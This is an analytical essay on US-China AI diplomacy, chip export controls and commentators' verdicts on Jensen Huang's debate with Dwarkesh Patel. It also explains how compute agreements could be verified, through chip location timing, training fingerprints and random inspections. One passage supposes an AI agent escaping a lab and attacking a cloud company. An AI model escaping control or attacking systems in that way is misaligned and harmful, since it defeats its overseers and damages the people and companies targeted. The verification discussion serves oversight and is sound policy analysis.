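Other governments were trying to write broader rules. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did.

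On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. China has long wanted the UN to lead on this. But four days earlier, Trump had told other Pacific leaders that America opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An agreement between America and China therefore looks more likely than a global one that includes both.

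### Checking data centers and chips

Researchers have worked out several ways to check compliance with an agreement on AI. Most of these methods would check how people build models, while Huang wanted to limit how people use them.

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centers | Small sites look like other buildings |
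| Location checks on chips | Chips that have left the permitted country | Says nothing about what the chips are doing |
| Records kept by the chips | Undeclared training runs | Covers only chips that the owner has declared |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips or networks | Work that doesn't match what the owner reported | Both countries must trust the device |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects | Witnesses may be too frightened to talk |

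A location check times how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. The server sends a request that only that chip can answer, using a secret key inside it. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. This could detect smuggled chips, as long as nobody can copy the key.

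Checking a training run is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model they are training. The lab would give inspectors a record of its training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, repeat small parts of the training and see whether the fingerprints match.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. Suppose a lab secretly uses 5% of its declared chips for a forbidden model, and checking one of those chips always reveals the violation. The chance that 59 random checks all miss those chips is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. If the lab uses only 0.5% of its chips, inspectors need about 600 checks to make the chance that low. These numbers are nearly the same whether the lab has a hundred thousand chips or a million.

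However, random checks can't find chips that aren't on the list, such as those in the hidden 5,000-chip clusters mentioned earlier. How much such a cluster matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Based on the earlier rough guesses about Mythos, 5,000 H100s would take between 2.4 and 47 years to train a similar model, so the cluster would be nearly useless for training one.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. If the 5,000 chips were H200s, they would fill 625 eight-chip servers, each able to run a 4-bit version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A government could therefore run a large hacking campaign on computers that inspectors would probably never find. Inspections might enforce a limit on training dangerous models, but they could not enforce a promise not to hack with existing ones.

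To check a promise about hacking, governments would have to investigate attacks afterwards, as they did after 2015. They can sometimes tell who broke into a network, but often can't tell whether the attackers used AI. An agreement that forbids certain targets would therefore make more sense than one that forbids certain tools. Shutting down a hospital, for example, would be a breach whatever software the attackers used.

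In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches that could eventually let countries check large-scale AI development and use. They warn that many of the necessary technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested.

Selling American chips to China could make inspections easier, since Nvidia could build checks into its own chips but not into Huawei's. Huang could have used this argument with Patel. But Beijing might not accept such chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied this.

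### What talks can do without inspections

Warnings, unlike promises, can be useful even between countries that distrust each other, because the recipient can often check them. If China reported that an AI agent had escaped from a lab and was attacking a particular cloud company, the company could look at its own records. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and their agreement included no inspections.

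The governments could also exchange safety tests. American and British officials have already tested Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, for hacking ability. Chinese officials can't test a closed American model the same way unless the company lets them, but an American lab could run tests designed by Chinese researchers. Neither side would have to reveal its models, though a lab could hide a bad result.

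Talks would do less to limit dangerous uses of open-weight models. Once a lab publishes one, criminals and other governments can use it, and neither Washington nor Beijing can make promises for them. An agreement could at most cover what labs do before they publish. Moonshot has tried to make one of its models worse at hacking without a treaty requiring it to, though the model remained very good at hacking. The two governments could agree to test for such skills before release, which would fit the exchange on testing that Bessent described.

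A hotline also doesn't help if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China had suspended several military talks in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it suspended talks on nuclear arms control in 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Kelly and colleagues want the two countries to get used to talking about AI before the first crisis, which seems sensible given this history.

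China might someday suspend the AI talks over chips as well. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported after the Shenzhen meeting that analysts saw the new American restrictions as a test of the improved relationship. But so far Beijing has kept talking. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety on the same day the toughest rule on renting chips took effect, so in November, at least, America didn't have to choose between controls and talks.

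Chip controls might even help the negotiations, because Washington could offer to relax them in return for inspections or limits on training. It would lose that option if it had already agreed to sell everything. H200s would be a weak offer, since Beijing has turned most of them away. Chinese labs would probably care more about regaining access to the chips they used to rent abroad.

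## How commentators judged the debate

Most reviewers of the interview thought Patel had argued better than Huang. They agreed less about whether the United States should sell the chips, and less still about whether Huang had been honest. Reviewers often mixed these questions together, although Huang could have argued badly for a good policy or sincerely believed a bad argument.

Five commentators explained their verdicts at some length: the economics blogger Smith, the AI blogger Zvi, the newsletter ChinaTalk, the technology journalist Kantrowitz, and the security writer Miessler (2026) in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*.

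| | Who argued better | Should America sell the chips? | Was Huang candid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Patel | Finds the case against coherent but not certain | Never gave a straight answer on the main point |
| Zvi | Patel | No | Mostly avoided provable falsehoods, but misled people |
| ChinaTalk | Patel | No, and it should sell less chipmaking equipment too | Willfully naive, and stretched the truth about factories |
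| Kantrowitz | Huang's answers "fell flat" | Takes no side | Evasive, perhaps because he couldn't say his best argument aloud |
| Miessler | Patel | No | Unable to hear the other side because of his pay |

### Who argued better

Smith thought Huang contradicted himself, above all in claiming that China could match Nvidia by connecting more old chips. He asked why, if that works so well, Nvidia earns up to $120 billion a year in profit from customers who could do the same. America's shortage of electricity is a partial answer, because it makes efficient chips worth more there than in China.

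Kantrowitz noticed that one of Huang's arguments was bad for Nvidia. Huang argued that China could build a model like Mythos because Anthropic had trained it on ordinary hardware. If he was right, other American labs may not need Nvidia's best chips, as Patel had been suggesting for much of the first hour.

Huang had had little practice debating chips and China. ChinaTalk counted more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer that he had done since the first chip controls in October 2022, and almost none of the hosts had really raised either subject. John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary who runs the think tank CSIS, asked no direct question about export controls. The podcaster Lex Fridman's one question on China was how it had built so many great companies. Ben Thompson of Stratechery did ask about exports, but mostly agreed with Huang.

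Alec Stapp, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, picked out the moment when Huang cited China's share of the world's mainstream chips and Patel answered in terms of computing power, measured in flops. An interviewer who didn't know the difference would have let the claim pass.

Some people blamed Patel. Tae Kim, a journalist who wrote a book about Nvidia, complained that Patel had taken Anthropic's view. This is largely accurate, since Patel's main example was an Anthropic model and he borrowed the comparison with nuclear weapons from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Patel was playing devil's advocate, and had argued the other side against Amodei in February.

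Others mostly discussed Huang's temper. Pirate Wires (2026) said the conversation was cordial until China came up, and called it one of the best summaries of two rival philosophies in American foreign policy. The argument peaked when Huang told Patel, "You're not talking to somebody who woke up a loser." The line became a meme, and Tom's Hardware put it in a headline. Kantrowitz compared the reactions to a Rorschach test, because some people saw Huang bravely facing a needlessly hostile interviewer and others saw him lose his composure over ordinary questions. ChinaTalk gave Huang credit for continuing the argument. When Patel offered to change the subject, Huang said there was no need and that he was enjoying it.

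The pseudonymous Twitter user teortaxes, whom ChinaTalk quoted at length, defended Huang. Teortaxes conceded that Huang is worse than his critics at building consistent, lawyerly arguments, but said he had never needed that skill. Huang rose from cleaning toilets to running Nvidia by judging which moves would strengthen or weaken his position. He might therefore predict events better than his debating suggests.

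This argument has some merit, since many good executives explain themselves badly. But Huang's record is best on chips and customers. He says he badly misjudged how much money an AI lab would need, and nothing in his career has tested his ability to predict what a Chinese hacker would do with more computing power.

### Who was right about exports

Smith pointed out that the two men were arguing only about controls on chips, not controls on the machines that make them. Hardly anyone in Washington openly wants to sell China the most advanced chipmaking machines. He thinks the controls on those machines have been a stunning success and are the only reason people still argue about the chips, because withholding Nvidia's chips would achieve little if China could make plenty of good ones itself.

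ChinaTalk was less satisfied with the equipment controls and wondered whether the chips were a distraction from them. It supported the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would apply the controls to all of China instead of to named companies and extend them to the servicing of machines already in Chinese factories. Allied governments would get a deadline to adopt similar rules, after which Washington would use its power over foreign products that depend on American technology.

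Several critics used Huang's point about energy against him. He had said that China has fully powered data centers standing empty. If so, they argued, those data centers mainly lack chips, and every chip Nvidia sold there could be used immediately. Patel had made much the same point during the interview.

Huang's critics were most willing to accept his argument about the American tech stack. Miessler agreed that the United States should want other countries to rely on its technology, but thought Huang was far too dismissive of the immediate danger. Nathan Leamer, a former adviser at the Federal Communications Commission, defended Huang, arguing that American technology should be the world's standard. The forecaster Peter Wildeford called the stickiness of software platforms Huang's strongest argument, but said it worked against Huang because the world was already locked into CUDA and sales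 to China would not deepen that dependence.

Wildeford was probably too confident about this. DeepSeek's work with Huawei on V4 shows that at least one important Chinese lab was less locked in to Nvidia's platform than he assumed. He also called Huang inconsistent for saying both that Chinese labs innovate despite the controls and that they will leave Nvidia's platform unless the company can sell to them. These claims are compatible, because a lab can innovate on any chip and still prefer the one it can buy.

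Zvi also argued that Beijing would presumably stop Nvidia's sales if they ever threatened Huawei, so the sales that go through will be the ones that help China and don't hurt Huawei. As he put it, "you only get to make sales that are a mistake." Beijing's handling of the H200 fits this argument quite well. Still, governments make mistakes too, and both sides can gain from the same sale, since every Chinese developer who wrote CUDA code for an H20 was useful to Nvidia.

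Kantrowitz thought Huang might have had a better argument that he couldn't make in public without annoying Beijing: American values are more likely to end up in AI models if the world builds them on Nvidia's chips. This is a weak argument for selling to China, because a lab chooses its own training data whatever chips it uses. DeepSeek built its earlier models on Nvidia hardware, and they still avoided topics that Beijing censors.

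One of Zvi's readers suggested Taiwan as another unspoken reason. If China can buy excellent chips made there, it has less reason to start a war that would probably destroy the factories. This argument deserves more attention than it got. However, Beijing turned away most of the H200s it could have had in 2026, so it apparently valued access to Taiwanese-made chips much less than building its own industry.

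### Whether Huang was candid

Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, thought Huang had openly admitted that his campaign against export controls was only about selling chips. Huang didn't quite say that. When Patel asked about Chinese models, Huang said it is good news when an AI model runs best on American technology. He also said it is bad news when models run best on foreign hardware. Zvi took this as proof that Huang cares only about hardware sales, though he found reactions like Alperovitch's slightly too harsh.

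The critics offered different explanations for Huang's evasions. Miessler blamed Huang's pay. Zvi suspected that Huang understands the objections and pretends not to. ChinaTalk called national security a blind spot for Huang, because he spent decades selling chips to gamers and had little reason to think about armies or deal with Washington. Kantrowitz noted that Huang has to keep the US government, China's leaders, his employees and his shareholders happy at the same time.

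Which of them is right affects how far Huang can be trusted. He could still be reliable on factories and packaging if he has a blind spot about security, but if he was pretending, it would be unwise to accept anything he said about China without checking it.

Huang's wrong figures look more like improvising under pressure than planned deception, though they don't settle the question. His figure of "millions" of Huawei chips made China look well supplied, while his claim of a hundredfold American lead in compute made America look safe. Each claim helped him at that moment, but they undermine each other.

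Huang answered questions under oath in the House interview of December 1, and lawmakers published the transcript three days later, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Over nearly 12 hours, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by a count in NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). The count is weak evidence about the April debate, because many of the questions were about his private life and Megaspeed, and a sworn witness has good reason not to guess.

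*Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that Huang said he was not aware the Chinese military used Nvidia's chips. He also said that he was unfamiliar with military uses of his technology and would defer to the government on them. If this is true, he was sincere with Patel but had dismissed the danger without looking into it, and his assurances about the harm from selling chips deserve little weight.

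### Krishnan's explanation

Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, thought he could predict anyone's reaction to the interview from whether they expect the leading labs to reach AGI (AI that roughly matches humans at most intellectual work) or superintelligence within a few years. He expected those who do to sympathize with Patel and the rest with Huang, and he asked to hear from anyone who didn't fit this pattern.

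Some invented numbers show why he might be right. Suppose a shipment of chips brings America a benefit of 10, but would do damage of 500 if AI soon becomes decisive for national security. Two people could agree on every fact about Huawei's factories and still disagree about the sale. Someone who sees a 1% chance of AI becoming decisive that soon expects damage of 5 and approves the sale, while someone who sees a 10% chance expects damage of 50 and refuses.

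Zvi replied that the case for controls doesn't require this belief. In the example, he mostly disputes the 10. He thinks exports reduce American supply while chips are scarce, so the benefit to America may be zero or negative. In that case, even a 1% chance of serious damage is enough reason to refuse. He also thinks Mythos has already shown that AI matters for security, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a related point.

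But Zvi accepts part of Krishnan's explanation. He says people who consider AGI implausible for at least ten years should be more receptive to Huang, though still not persuaded. He thinks Huang's arguments would be strong only for someone who also believes it won't much matter who has the compute or whose models people use. He asks whether such people are betting against Nvidia's shares. The question isn't quite fair, because someone could own the shares because they expect AI to be a very profitable ordinary technology, without thinking that a lead in compute decides wars.

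Zvi expects superintelligence, so his reaction fits Krishnan's pattern. ChinaTalk is a better counterexample, because it sided with Patel while arguing that people were too excited about AI hacking. It said that armies can disconnect important networks and adapt in other ways, and that even a much later version of Mythos could not keep the Strait of Hormuz open. Smith's reasons also had little to do with superintelligence. He thought an edge in hacking might help balance China's advantage in making drones and other weapons. Belief in AGI probably does make people more likely to side with Patel, but some side with him without that belief.

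### Ball's complaint about one-sided research

Ball thought Huang had mostly failed, and was sorry that he had. He said almost everyone in AI policy research favors export controls, and that young researchers find it nearly impossible to be taken seriously unless they do too. "Monocultures are usually bad," he wrote. Ball is enthusiastic about AI, and he thought the interview showed how little practice people on his side had at defending their arguments.

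Zvi answered that a debate should look one-sided when one side is mainly a company trying to make money at everyone else's expense. He said he wanted to hear good arguments against controls but hadn't heard any.

If Ball is right that opposing controls hurts researchers' careers, Zvi's reply is weaker than it sounds. Researchers who fear this will write fewer papers against controls, which partly explains the lack of good arguments against them. Nvidia can afford to fund such research, but readers would discount it because Nvidia paid for it.

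The articles by ITIF and Phillips-Robins on the H200 show that researchers don't all agree. The administration also approved H200 sales despite the near-agreement among them, so who gets to talk to the president is probably at least as big a risk to good decisions as researchers thinking alike.

### Who was doing the judging

These verdicts are a poor guide to public opinion. The writers are mostly Americans who follow AI closely, and several had supported export controls for years. They also read each other. Smith recommended Zvi's breakdown before giving his own verdict, and many of the short reactions above come from Zvi's selection. Zvi acknowledged that Huang had other defenders, but found their arguments poor. He called the podcaster Ed Elson's defense the most serious attempt, but thought Elson's own metaphors supported the opposite view.

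Comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site have a similar problem, since Patel's regular listeners wrote them. One commenter found Huang evasive and quick to attack when cornered. Another came away less sure about owning Nvidia shares. Investors as a group seem to have been unconcerned, since Kantrowitz reported that the share price didn't drop in response. However, they were judging Nvidia's future sales, which might not suffer even if Huang lost an argument about national security.

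### What the interview changed

There is little sign that the interview changed American policy. Washington kept widening access to the H200 in the following months, which was closer to Huang's position than to Patel's. The November rule on renting chips favored Patel's position, but it came seven months after the interview, during the Megaspeed investigation.

At the Senate hearing on December 3, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego asked whether Huang's contact with a suspected Chinese agent had influenced his lobbying. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) shows Gallego quoting Huang's statements from a May 2025 earnings call and a more recent interview, but not from the podcast.

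Huang recorded that interview with Bloomberg in October. In it, he said that America had "made a mistake" over the Chinese market and that the mistake was "hard to unwind" (Carbonaro, 2026, *Jensen Huang’s defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair*). So six months of criticism had not changed his mind about exports or put him off difficult interviews. In September he told Ezra Klein that labs shouldn't release models they can't control, and he supported outside auditors, according to Dina.

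Nvidia did change its conduct in November, for other reasons. When it announced Huang's reinstatement on November 23, the company said it would hire a chief compliance officer and continue investigating reports of a foreign intelligence effort against him. The board also said it was satisfied with his candor, though it was not judging what he had told Patel. Nvidia now requires some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, according to industry analyst Nick Patience. The software tracks more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold.

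Congress may still take more interest in what Huang said in April. Patience notes that Democrats have promised vigorous oversight and take control in January. At the hearing, Gallego warned Huang that Democrats would then have a lot more subpoena power.
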